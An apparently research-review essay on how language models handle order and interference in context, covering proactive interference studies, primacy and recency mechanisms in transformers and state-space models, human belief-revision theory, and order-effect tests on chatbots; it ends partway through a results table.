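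In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested models for proactive interference using streams of updates. Each stream updated the values of 46 keys, such as "visual art" or "landform", between 3 and 400 times each, with the updates to different keys mixed together. At the end, the model had to report the latest value of every key.

Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. Most medium-sized models were at zero after 400 updates, though the largest models stayed much more accurate. When there were few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one. As the number of updates grew, models gave values from further back in the stream, and eventually many answers were values that had never appeared.

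Telling the model to forget the earlier values hardly helped. It raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and the wrong answers then tended to be values from just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange, consisting of a question about the current values, an invented reply and a new request, as if one task had ended and another had begun. Gemini Flash 2.0 then did as well after 150 updates as it did after 30 to 45 without the exchange.

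More updates also mean more text, so these results could partly reflect length. Wang and Sun tried to rule this out by keeping the stream of updates fixed and varying how many keys they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right when asked about two keys and under 5% right when asked about 46. This design holds input length constant, but it changes how many answers the model must give and leaves the number of old values per key the same. The result is evidence that the model is limited in how many lookups it can do at once, which may not be the same as interference.

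Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, added the missing control for length. They changed one variable repeatedly and used unrelated lines to keep the total length equal. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable had never changed, and got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o also made errors once there were 64 old values, but it answered every prompt of the same length (320 lines) correctly when there were none. For simple lookups like these, the errors came from the old values rather than the length of the prompt.

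The current value was also still present in the model's internal state. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the value from the model's activity at the point of answering. When Qwen gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%. When they shuffled the labels as a check, the figure was at most 6.4%. The old values also received 19.4 percentage points more of the attention on these errors than on correct answers.

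A toy model shows how old values can win even when none of them outscores the current one. Suppose the model copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight, and the current value's score beats each of *k* old ones by *a*. Then

probability of the current value = 1 / (1 + *k* × exp(−*a*))

With *a* = 3, the current value is selected 95% of the time when there is one old value, 83% when there are four, 50% when there are 20 and 24% when there are 64. Plotted against the logarithm of *k*, these percentages form an S-shaped curve with a nearly straight middle, which resembles the decline Wang and Sun measured. The curve doesn't fit their finding that when all the updates to a key came in one block, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates and then collapsed.

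Position and interference can also combine. Guo and colleagues wrote conversations in which the user mentions an old preference again and says explicitly that it no longer applies. Moving this remark closer to the question, while keeping the messages identical, raised the share of Qwen's answers that used the old preference from 14.8% to 36.7%. This is a recency effect in the strict sense, and it favours the outdated preference. GPT-4o never used the old preference in either arrangement.

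Newer models handle the simple version well. With 256 old values and brief reasoning, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. But in warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18, with another nine cut off by the output limit. Both got all 40 right when they received the final state directly. Interference probably doesn't explain all of these failures, since each operation depends on earlier ones and one mistake can make every later result wrong. The variable-tracking task that Qwen3-8B failed has the same structure on a much smaller scale.

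### Whether the first or the latest value survives

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared the two directions of interference in 39 models. Every model read the same kind of stream, in which each key took a series of values, and had to report either the first value of each key or the latest. With 50 values per key, average accuracy on the first value was 96%. With 300, it was 25% on the first value and 3% on the latest. All 39 models were more accurate overall on the first value.

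In the comparable human experiments, people learn one set of pairs and then a second set with the same cues, and the second set usually interferes with memory of the first more than the first interferes with the second. Chattaraj and Raj conclude that models show the opposite pattern, but the gap between scores for first and latest values varied greatly between models. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 and 170. A fixed property of the architecture should not vary that much.

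The comparison has another weakness. The streams seem to have opened with the initial values of all 46 keys and then mixed the updates together. If so, the first values were grouped together, while the latest ones were scattered among older values. Part of the first values' advantage might come from this layout. Also, people in the classic experiments never had to pick out the last of 300 values.

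The two studies of update streams also had different results for model size. Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted proactive interference better, whereas Chattaraj and Raj found no reliable relationship (R² = 0.06). Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the results differ because their sample had more models that use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes total size a poor measure of capacity.

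### Competition instead of decay

Text in a context window doesn't fade with time, but an early message competes with more text as the conversation gets longer. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that standard attention has no mechanism for suppressing outdated text.

Human findings about interference between memories are the most likely to apply to language models. Psychologists have long argued that people forget mainly because memories interfere with each other, and less because memories fade. Janik compared the two effects in GPT-J by adding text between the facts and the question. Long runs of the phrase "Humpty Dumpty" lowered recall slowly. Ten additional facts lowered it much more than filler of about the same length, especially when they were about the same people, even though they didn't contradict the original facts.

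Those facts about the same people also removed the recency effect, as counting did in Glanzer and Cunitz's experiment, but the cause is probably different. Counting is nothing like a list of words, and it removes the effect in people by keeping them busy. That explanation doesn't apply to GPT-J, whose recency effect persisted despite the unrelated sentences before every question and disappeared only when similar material was added.

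Like people, language models can also confuse overlapping facts. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of pairs of invented objects and places, with each object in 1 to 20 places, and then asked it whether particular pairs had been on the list. It recognised about 97% or more of the real pairs throughout, but its rate of false alarms, in which it accepted new combinations of familiar names, rose from 17% to 53%. In a human experiment that they cite, false alarms rose from 9% to 22% as the number of associations went from one to four, while recognition of the real pairs did not consistently decline.

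More surprisingly, GPT-J also benefited from spaced repetition. It recalled facts from a list better when the list appeared twice, and better still when filler text separated the two copies. Psychologists usually link this benefit in people to the way memories settle over time, which cannot explain it in GPT-J.

Language models are worse than people at discarding outdated material. Wang and Sun cite experiments in which people's recall of the latest item levels off as older ones accumulate, and others in which an instruction to forget reduces interference. The models they tested showed neither pattern. The human plateau presumably comes from much shorter sequences, since people are unlikely to complete a test with 18,400 updates, so that comparison is weaker than the one involving instructions to forget.

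The risk of interference with an instruction at the start of a chat depends on what comes later. An unrevised rule has no older versions to compete with, and a long stretch of unrelated talk should interfere with it less than a second set of similar rules would. The risk is higher for a rule that the user has changed twice, because the model can still read both discarded versions.

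## Why models favour the beginning and the end

Many models have retrieved items from the two ends of a context better than items from the middle. Interference explains why a crowded context is hard to use, but it doesn't explain this pattern. Some researchers attribute it to the network's design, which may favour certain positions before any training. Others attribute it to training, which may reward a model more for retrieving text from some positions than from others.

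### How layers of attention favour early tokens

Most language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of attention layers. A causal mask prevents each token from attending to any token after it. Without the mask, a model learning to predict the next token could look it up. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) treats the mask as a graph with one-way links, which run from each token to the tokens that can attend to it. The first token has links to all the later ones, and the last has none to any other.

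A single layer need not favour any position. Suppose a text has four tokens, and each attends equally to itself and everything before it. The fourth token's output is then a quarter of each. But the second layer attends to the outputs of the first layer, and these are already mixtures. The first token makes up all of its own output, half of the second token's, a third of the third's and a quarter of the fourth's. When the second layer averages the four outputs, the first token's share of the result is

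(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 52%

The fourth token's share is 6% because it appears in only one of the four mixtures and makes up a quarter of it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved where this leads. In a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% at every position as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. For any later token, in position *j*, the share after *t* layers is at most

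*C* × (1 − (*j* − 1)*ε*)^*t*

where *C* and *ε* are constants between 0 and 1. This limit shrinks exponentially with depth, and it shrinks faster for later tokens. The proof assumes that the network's weights stay bounded, and it relies on the attention formula never giving a permitted token a weight of exactly zero. Restricting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the concentration but doesn't stop it.

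Position encodings have the opposite effect, favouring nearby tokens. They give attention information about token positions that it would otherwise get only from the mask. One kind lowers a token's score by a fixed penalty *m* for every token of distance. Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on their positions, which tends to favour nearby tokens more gently. For the fixed penalty, Wu and colleagues calculate that the most influential token in a network of *t* layers is about *t*/(e^*m* − 1) tokens back. If *m* is 0.5, that is 49 tokens back in a 32-layer network and 99 in a 64-layer one. Adding layers therefore moves the peak towards the start, and increasing the penalty moves it towards the end. In both cases there is only one peak, so this calculation does not explain a U-shaped curve, which has two.

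### The bypass around attention

Real transformers don't collapse onto the first token, and Wu and colleagues left this gap between theory and observation as an open problem. The missing piece is probably the residual connection. Each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so part of a token's content moves up the network without passing through attention. If half of the content bypasses attention at each layer, the four-token example produces a U:

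| Token | Share after one layer | After two layers | After three layers | After two layers with the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 52% | 72% | 26% |
| Second | 25% | 27% | 20% | 19% |
| Third | 25% | 15% | 6% | 16% |
| Fourth | 25% | 6% | 2% | 39% |

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested this idea on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured how much of the signal bypassed attention in each layer and used this to predict how much each position would influence the next token. They then measured the influence directly, as the effect of a small change to each input token on the probability of the model's prediction. On an error scale where 1 means placing all the influence at the wrong end of the text, the attention-only theory averaged 0.62 and theirs 0.09. When they strengthened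 or weakened attention relative to the bypass in six models, the influence shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

The U-shaped pattern appears even before training. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) gave a 24-layer Qwen2 network random weights and found that the first and last tokens of a 2,048-token text had far more influence on the final state than the middle ones. Removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference. A pretrained version of the same network still had the U shape, and the ratio between its highest and lowest points was about 1,000, up from about 100 in the untrained network.

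Recent models find single facts in the middle of long texts almost perfectly, even though they still use causal masks, so Chowdhury goes too far in calling the lost-in-the-middle effect a "structural inevitability". Influence here means sensitivity to small changes, and a model may need very little of it to retrieve a fact. Herasimchyk and colleagues are more careful and leave the connection between influence and retrieval to future work.

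The recency in the untrained network is also too narrow to explain much. The bypass favours only the last token, whereas recency effects in recall cover whole words and facts. In the pretrained network, the extra influence extended over the last 10–15% of the text. Training must therefore have produced most of the recency that matters in practice.

The causal mask is an unlikely cause of instruction drift. If its effect on each token's influence were decisive, it would help a system prompt, which sits near the start of the context, and deeper networks should follow early instructions more reliably, other things being equal.

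### Attention sinks

Trained transformers have another bias towards the start. Many attention heads give a large share of their weight to the first token, even when it is only a marker with no meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a 15-billion-parameter model that gave its first token an average of 46.7% of its attention across all layers, and 83% in one layer.

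The usual explanation is that attention weights must sum to one, so a head's weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this. Sinks formed during training in ordinary models, but not in models of up to a billion parameters whose attention weights no longer had to sum to one. The weight on a sink may also contribute nothing to the head's output. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sinks disappear when each head has a gate that can shrink its output to almost nothing. Rizwan and colleagues report that gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%.

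Wu and colleagues connect sinks to the mask, because both favour the same tokens. For example, if a model's mask lets all later tokens attend to an opening block, sinks form throughout the block, and their theory predicts that influence will concentrate there too. Chowdhury goes further and argues that the geometry of the network makes sinks unavoidable. But in Chowdhury's model of an untrained network, every token attends evenly to everything before it, so no head has a sink. Gated models have no sinks either, even though they keep the causal mask. The mask may explain where a sink forms, but training and the rule that attention weights sum to one are needed to create it.

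It is also unclear whether a sink helps a model use early text, since attention to a start marker isn't attention to the instruction that follows it. Rizwan and colleagues trained tiny transformers to retrieve a value from a short sequence. When they scored a model only on its final answer rather than on every token, the sink shrank from 31.6% of attention to 4.9%, while retrieval stayed about the same. This is weak evidence that the two are independent, because the models were right only about a third of the time, compared with 25% for guessing any value in the sequence, and the sink varied from 9% to 46% between runs differing only in random seed.

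### What training rewards

To test the effect of training demands, Salvatore and colleagues trained three networks (GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and a Llama model with a billion parameters) from random weights on human memory tasks. They used lists of 64 random nouns so that the networks could not learn habits of emphasis from human writing.

In the free recall task, the models had to output the whole list in any order, so every position was equally important. All three recalled nearly everything, which left little room for accuracy to vary with position. They showed primacy in the order of their answers, tending to start with the first items and continue in sequence, as people often do.

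In the running span task, the model had to output only the last few items, from one to seven depending on the trial. The final item was needed in every trial, and the seventh from the end in about one trial in seven. The model recalled the items nearest the end better, and these were also the items it had needed to output most often.

Training on both tasks together gave the two GPT-2 models a U-shaped curve when they recalled the whole list. The Llama model still recalled almost everything, but it now began some answers at the start of the list and others at the end. Salvatore and colleagues then used a task closer to ordinary language modelling, in which the model saw part of a sequence again and had to continue it. The U-shaped curve appeared when questions about any part of the sequence were mixed with questions concentrated near the end. It was much smaller in the Llama model.

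The recency effect is easy to explain because the training tasks required recent items more often. The primacy effect is harder to explain because free recall gave no extra reward for early items. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that it came from processing the list in one direction, so they trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and updates an internal state of fixed size, recalled the first items almost perfectly and usually started with them. T5, a transformer whose encoder lets every item attend to every other in both directions, recalled items about equally well at every position and was about equally likely to start with any of them.

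In T5's encoder, later items influence earlier ones as much as the reverse, so the first item can't build up the advantage it had in the four-token example. T5 reads the list differently from the other network, but both write their answers one token at a time. Salvatore and colleagues are therefore not quite right to attribute the difference to "autoregressive" processing, in which a model produces each item from those before it. The two networks also differ in many other respects, so the comparison suggests that reading direction matters but doesn't isolate its effect.

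Wu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training small attention networks to find the label of a matching item among eight. When the correct item was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favoured early positions more. When it was always first or last, networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle, while a network with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the start. None of the other training data patterns they tried produced this U-shaped bias.

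Salvatore and colleagues also tested whether their models needed attention sinks. Disabling the layers with the strongest sinks removed the primacy effect and reduced free recall, but had no significant effect on running span. Disabling a whole layer removes much more than its sink, and in the GPT-2 models recall fell across the entire list. But disrupting attention to other positions harmed recall only near those positions, which suggests that the first position has a special role in these models. This is better evidence than Rizwan and colleagues' tiny transformers provide, at least for tasks that require the whole list.

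The two accounts are compatible if a model's design determines which positions are easiest to use and its training determines how well it learns to use the rest. This would also explain why the curve has flattened or changed shape in newer models. However, the training experiments show only that certain demands can produce a U-shaped curve. Predicting the next word clearly depends on recent words, but none of these experiments measured how often predicting ordinary training text requires information from the beginning of a document.

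### The curve in models without attention

State-space models provide a test of explanations based on attention, because they don't use it. Such a model reads the text in order and keeps a state of fixed size. For a single number in the state, the update at each token is roughly

new state = *a* × old state + *b* × new input

where *a* is between 0 and 1. After *k* more tokens, an input retains a fraction *a*^*k* of its original strength. If *a* is 0.9, 12% is left after 20 tokens, and if *a* is 0.999, 98% is left. In Mamba, the best-known model of this kind, *a* and *b* vary with the input. Since every input fades, a state-space model should show recency and no primacy.

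In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 facts such as "Mike likes Todd" and asked it to complete one of them. The model best recalled facts at the beginning and end of the list. Random tokens between the list and the question lowered recall throughout, but most for the last facts, as expected if the recency effect comes from an internal state that fades.

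They traced the primacy to a small set of channels, or separate strands of the state, that forget very little. Keeping the first fact out of these channels sharply reduced recall of it, while doing the same to randomly chosen channels had little effect. This shows where the model stores the first fact, but not why it recalls that fact better than the middle ones. A channel that forgets slowly should preserve the middle facts at least as well. In another experiment, they started one layer's state with random numbers instead of the usual zeros, and recall of the middle improved and the curve flattened. The first facts may therefore benefit from entering an empty state.

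In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita (2025) found primacy without recency. Morita trained S4, an older state-space model, to recognise which numbers had appeared in a list of 64 to 256 numbers. It did best on the earliest numbers and worst on the latest ones when tested immediately after the list. The model had only one state-space layer, so its primacy can't have built up over many layers as it does in Wu and colleagues' theory.

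Morita also trained an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, which was equally accurate at every position. Reading in one direction is therefore not enough to produce primacy. This seems to conflict with the strong primacy in Salvatore and colleagues' recurrent network, but that network had to produce the whole list, and starting at the beginning is a useful strategy for that. Morita's only had to answer yes or no to whether it recognised a number, and starting at the beginning doesn't help with that.

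In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) compared four transformers with three state-space or recurrent models and found that the differences in positional preference did not correspond to architecture. They repeated one token throughout a random sequence and measured which of the tokens that had followed it earlier each model predicted would follow it again. Mistral favoured tokens that had followed the later occurrences, and Falcon-Mamba favoured those that had followed the earlier ones. Gemma's preference peaked in the middle when there were few repetitions and moved towards the end when there were more.

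Mamba can even develop something like an attention sink. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues proved in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) that in a simplified version of Mamba, the vectors of later tokens almost always converge on the direction of the first token or its exact opposite. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, the concentration on the first token increased in deeper layers. This resembles Wu and colleagues' result, but Mamba has no attention weights that must sum to one.

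Attention is therefore only one way to produce primacy and recency. The causal mask and sinks may still explain the curve in transformers, but a general explanation has to cover networks that have neither. This matters because some current models mix the two designs. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 keep a fixed-size state, and the model has no position encoding.

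### The same curve in people

Morita points out that the models have no equivalent of rehearsal, the silent repetition that helps people remember the first words of a list. Rehearsal loosely resembles the way a transformer's first token contributes to the processing of every later one. But people choose to rehearse, and an experimenter can prevent it by keeping them busy, whereas the causal mask is always there.

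Mamba's fading state is fairly similar to the short-term store that may hold the last words in people, and extra material weakens the recency effect in both. A transformer has no such store, and unrelated sentences did not remove GPT-J's recency effect. If recency in people does come from a short-term store, Mamba is a better comparison than a transformer.

Other psychologists explain the pattern by distinctiveness. An item at either end of a list has close neighbours on only one side, so people are less likely to confuse it with another item. This explanation could apply more easily to a model, because it concerns how alike the items are and does not depend on a particular kind of storage. The Mamba experiments offer some support, since the dip in the middle was deeper when every fact in the list used the same verb than when the verbs varied. Airlangga and colleagues attribute this to the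 way repetition changes Mamba's rate of forgetting, but greater confusion among similar facts would have the same effect.

In 1991 John Anderson and Lael Schooler offered a different kind of explanation. They argued that memory keeps available what a person is most likely to need, which makes forgetting an adaptation to the environment. They looked at how often words recurred in newspaper headlines and in speech to children, and how often people reappeared as senders of email. The longer it had been since a word or sender last appeared, the less likely it was to appear again, and the probability fell along a curve much like the human forgetting curve.

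This argument explains recency but not primacy. To explain primacy, Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2021 theoretical analysis, which found that favouring the beginning is the best strategy when someone has to recall a whole list and every item matters equally. Their own models, trained on that task, also learned to start at the beginning.

People and models therefore seem more alike in the demands they face than in their mechanisms. Both need recent material more often than older material, and both sometimes have to go through a whole sequence. These demands may produce similar curves through quite different mechanisms. But T5 showed no primacy on the same free recall task as the other networks, so a system also needs a mechanism that makes the beginning a good place to start recalling.

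The evidence that demands shape the curve is also stronger for models. Salvatore and colleagues changed the training demands and found that the curve changed, while Anderson and Schooler could only show that two curves have the same shape. Anderson and Schooler's argument also concerns elapsed time, whereas a model's context has only position.

A chatbot trained on ordinary text might also have learned to favour beginnings and endings from human writers, who often put their main points there. Its curve could then resemble the human one even if its own training demands were different. The networks trained on random lists show that the curve can arise without such imitation, but they can't show how much imitation contributes in a commercial model.

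A developer can change what a model's training demands, for example by adding long conversations in which an early rule still matters at the end. If the demand account is right, this should make the model better at using early text, and the human curve would be a poor guide to which positions the model uses poorly.

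## Combining evidence in sequence

The order of evidence can change a judgement even when people remember all of it. A juror who remembers every witness still has to combine their testimony into one verdict, and some ways of combining it lead to a different verdict when the witnesses appear in a different order.

In the best-known example, published in 1946, Solomon Asch read students a list of six traits and asked for their impression of the person described. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another heard the same words in reverse. The first group formed a more favorable impression, and *Learning about causal relations that change over time* uses this result as its standard example of a primacy effect. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because six words are easy to remember.

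Asch thought the first words changed the meaning of the later ones. "Critical", for example, suggests good judgement in someone intelligent and fault-finding in someone envious. Norman Anderson offered a simpler account, in which the words keep their meanings but the later ones count for less.

### Averaging with falling attention

On Anderson's account, an impression is a weighted average of the items:

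impression = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *s*ᵢ is how favourable item *i* is on its own, and *w*ᵢ is the weight the listener gives it. The full version also includes the listener's initial impression. Suppose a good trait is worth 100 and a bad one 0. With equal weights, three of each give an impression of 50 in either order. If the listener's attention fades and the weights fall from 1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, the impression is 60 when the good traits come first and 40 when the bad ones do.

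In 1963 Anderson and Hubert asked some listeners to recall the words as well as judge the person, and the primacy effect largely disappeared. This supports the idea that attention normally falls as the list goes on, since people who expect a memory test have to listen to all of it. The result is harder to reconcile with Asch's account, because the first words should affect how people interpret the later ones whether or not there is a test.

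Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000), in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, object that the theory doesn't specify what makes attention fall. Without a stated cause, the theory can describe any order effect after the fact, since it could just as easily explain recency by assuming that the weights rise.

The same average can also be written as a running revision, which shows how easily recency arises:

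new impression = old impression + *c* × (new item − old impression)

To keep a plain average, the fraction *c* has to shrink with every item, from 1/2 at the second to 1/3 at the third and so on. If someone instead always moves 30% of the way towards the latest item, then after six items the last has 30% of the weight and the first has about 5%. This happens even if they forget nothing, because each revision reduces the weight of everything before it. Primacy requires *c* to shrink faster than it does for a plain average.

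### What an ideal reasoner would do

Bayes' theorem gives a standard to compare these rules with. A Bayesian starts with odds on a hypothesis and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

final odds = starting odds × ratio for item 1 × ratio for item 2

Suppose the odds on guilt start at 1 to 1. A fingerprint that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty raises them to 4 to 1, and an alibi that is four times as likely if the defendant is innocent brings them back to 1 to 1. Hearing the alibi first gives the same result, because multiplication doesn't depend on order. Order also makes no difference when pieces of evidence overlap, as long as the judge allows for the overlap.

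An ideal Bayesian should therefore show no order effect when the order carries no information. But order is often informative. A witness usually has a reason for changing their story, and when conditions change, the latest reading is the most relevant. A chatbot user's later instructions also often replace earlier ones. Recency is an error only if the order is arbitrary, so experimenters shuffle it.

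### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to predict when people show primacy and when they show recency. In their belief-adjustment model of 1992, a person starts from their current belief and adjusts it for each new item:

new belief = old belief + *w* × (evidence − reference point)

or, in symbols,

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ × [*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*]

*S*ₖ is the strength of the belief after item *k*, from 0 to 1, and *S*ₖ₋₁ is its strength just before that item, which Hogarth and Einhorn call the anchor. *x*ₖ is the item, *s*(*x*ₖ) is the person's own rating of it, *R* is the reference point they compare it with, and *w*ₖ is the weight of the adjustment.

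People can encode evidence in two ways. In the evaluation mode, they treat each item as counting for or against the hypothesis, so the rating runs from −1 to +1 and the reference point is zero. For example, a juror might take an alibi as a point against guilt. In the estimation mode, they treat each item as suggesting a position on the same scale as the belief, so the rating runs from 0 to 1 and the reference point is the current belief. For example, someone might keep a running opinion of a film as they read one review that gives it 60% and another that gives it 90%.

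The weight depends on how much room the belief has to move:

*w*ₖ = α × *S*ₖ₋₁ if the evidence is below the reference point

*w*ₖ = β × (1 − *S*ₖ₋₁) if it is above

α and β run from 0 to 1 and measure the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. A strong belief can therefore fall a long way but can't rise much. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect.

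For example, a person in the evaluation mode might start with a belief of 0.5, have full sensitivity (α = β = 1), and receive one piece of evidence worth +0.6 and one worth −0.6.

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Against, then for | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

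The last item has the larger effect on the final belief in both orders. A Bayesian whose belief rose from 0.5 to 0.8 after the first item would return to 0.5 after an equally strong opposing item, a drop of 0.3. Here the drop is 0.48, because the first item raised the belief and the second lowers a higher belief by more.

The gap between the two final beliefs is 0.36, or 0.6 × 0.6. In general it is

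(β × strength of the item in favour) × (α × strength of the item against)

whatever the starting belief. Halving both sensitivities would cut the gap from 0.36 to 0.09, so even a moderately cautious judge should show much less recency than this example.

In the evaluation mode, order makes no difference if all the evidence points the same way. Each favourable item closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1. Starting from 0.5, items worth +0.6 and +0.3 lead to 0.86 in either order.

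In the estimation mode, by contrast, recency can appear even when neither item counts against the hypothesis. Suppose the belief starts at 0.5 and the two items suggest 0.9 and 0.6. With full sensitivity, the 0.9 item raises the belief to 0.70, and the 0.6 item then lowers it to 0.63, even though 0.6 is above the starting point. In the reverse order, the belief ends at 0.71.

### Judging step by step or at the end

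These calculations describe step-by-step judgement, in which a person revises their opinion after each item. In end-of-sequence judgement, the person waits until they have seen every item, then decides once. Hogarth and Einhorn supposed that people who wait anchor on the first item and make a single adjustment for all the rest. This adjustment tends to be too small, which produces primacy.

Waiting takes effort, though. If the items are complicated, people can't keep them all in mind, so they revise as they go even when the experimenter asks only for a final answer. A long series has a further effect, because people get tired and their sensitivity to new evidence falls. Hogarth and Einhorn treated up to about 12 items as a short series and 17 or more as a long one. For the evaluation mode, they predicted the following:

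| Series | Evidence | Items | Opinion after each item | One opinion at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Mixed | Simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short | Mixed | Complex | Recency | Recency |
| Short | All one way | Simple | No effect | Primacy |
| Short | All one way | Complex | No effect | No effect |
| Long | Either | Either | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

The table accounts for some results that otherwise look contradictory. Asch's students heard a few simple words and judged once, and they showed primacy. Engel and colleagues' mock jurors had more complicated evidence and gave more weight to the later evidence. Hovland and Mandell gave a questionnaire after each side of an argument and mostly found recency. But Lund also measured opinions between the two sides, and his students showed primacy, so the table doesn't explain the disagreement that started this research.

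It can also be hard to tell which row of the table applies. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* considers whether the belief-adjustment model explains how people gamble when pumping up a virtual balloon that may burst. The players could have been evaluating each pump or estimating from a run of them. They revised their choices step by step, but may also have relied on an overall impression of earlier balloons, or switched between the two. If researchers can choose the row after seeing the result, the table will fit almost any result. The best tests fix the type of evidence and the timing of the judgements in advance.

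### How the predictions fared

The prediction that mixed evidence produces recency has held up well. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) found significant recency when two items conflicted, and more recency when the items differed more in value. Training people to understand the task and assess the evidence did not remove the effect.

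The theory was less accurate for evidence that all points one way. It predicts no order effect for two favourable items in this kind of task, but when the same people judged several combinations, Tubbs and colleagues found that the size of the recency effect depended mainly on how far apart the two items were, whether or not they conflicted.

The theory could explain this result if the subjects were estimating, but Tubbs and colleagues had set an evaluation task, so this explanation means changing the assumed mode after the result is known. In estimation, the order effect does depend on the distance between the items. Items at 0.9 and 0.6 gave a gap of about 0.08 between the two orders in the earlier example, while items at 0.8 and 0.7 would give a gap of only about 0.01.

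A different rule gives the same pattern more naturally. Suppose people update roughly as Bayesians do but carry forward only part of their previous belief, so that with each new item

new log odds = *c* × old log odds + log of the likelihood ratio

If *c* is 0.8, evidence with a ratio of 4 followed by evidence with a ratio of 1/4 takes a belief from 50% to 43%, and the reverse order takes it to 57%. Two favourable items also produce a small recency effect, because the first loses a fifth of its weight when the second arrives. If *c* is above 1, the old belief counts for too much, which produces primacy. This model is a special case of a rule that the economist David Grether proposed for people who neglect or overweight what they already believed.

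Practice has had inconsistent effects on recency. Wang and colleagues had 140 students play a naval officer who must decide whether an aircraft is friendly from two clues, its route and its reply to a warning. Before training, the students put the chance that the aircraft was friendly at 41.9 out of 100 when a good sign came before a bad one and at 50.8 when the bad sign came first. This difference of 8.9 points is about what the belief-adjustment model gives if each clue has an effective strength of 0.3. Training consisted of four blocks of 36 trials in which the students learned each aircraft's true identity. The recency effect had disappeared by the third block.

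Wang and colleagues attribute this to confidence. Any new clue can shift the belief of a student with no experience, while an experienced student reacts less strongly and more accurately. For the students who saw equal numbers of friendly and hostile aircraft, training trials with conflicting clues were evenly split between the two, so these students could learn that 50 was the right answer in either order.

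*Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) later reached the opposite conclusion in three experiments with almost the same task, which used planes, routes and identification signals. The results generally confirmed Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions even though participants received feedback. Training also failed in the experiments of Tubbs and colleagues, so the disappearance of recency looks like a result of one training schedule rather than a general benefit of experience.

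Accountants have tested the theory more than most. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) points out that auditors continually update their beliefs as evidence comes in, so the order in which they examine it could affect what they conclude about a company's accounts. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts tested how tax professionals judged ambiguous tax treatments. The order of the evidence affected the judgements of experienced professionals but not those of inexperienced ones, who followed the client's preference instead.

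Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), in *Belief Revision in Accounting*, reviewed this literature across auditing, tax and financial accounting and described some of its results as mixed. They also found that most studies varied one factor at a time. This is a serious gap because most of the predictions in the table concern combinations. For example, the theory predicts that the complexity of the evidence matters more when people judge at the end, but a study that varies only complexity can't test this.

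### Language models and Asch's traits

A chatbot's answer to Asch's task depends on how the question is asked. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, generated 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same three good and three bad traits, but one description began with the good traits and the other with the bad ones.

When GPT-4o had to pick one candidate to interview, it chose the one whose good traits were listed first in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose each equally often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every time, often saying that the candidates were identical.

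Hämäläinen then asked the models to rate each candidate separately, from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Claude usually gave both candidates the same score, but when the scores differed, all three models favoured the candidate whose good traits came last.

| Model | Higher rating with good traits first | Higher rating with good traits last | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
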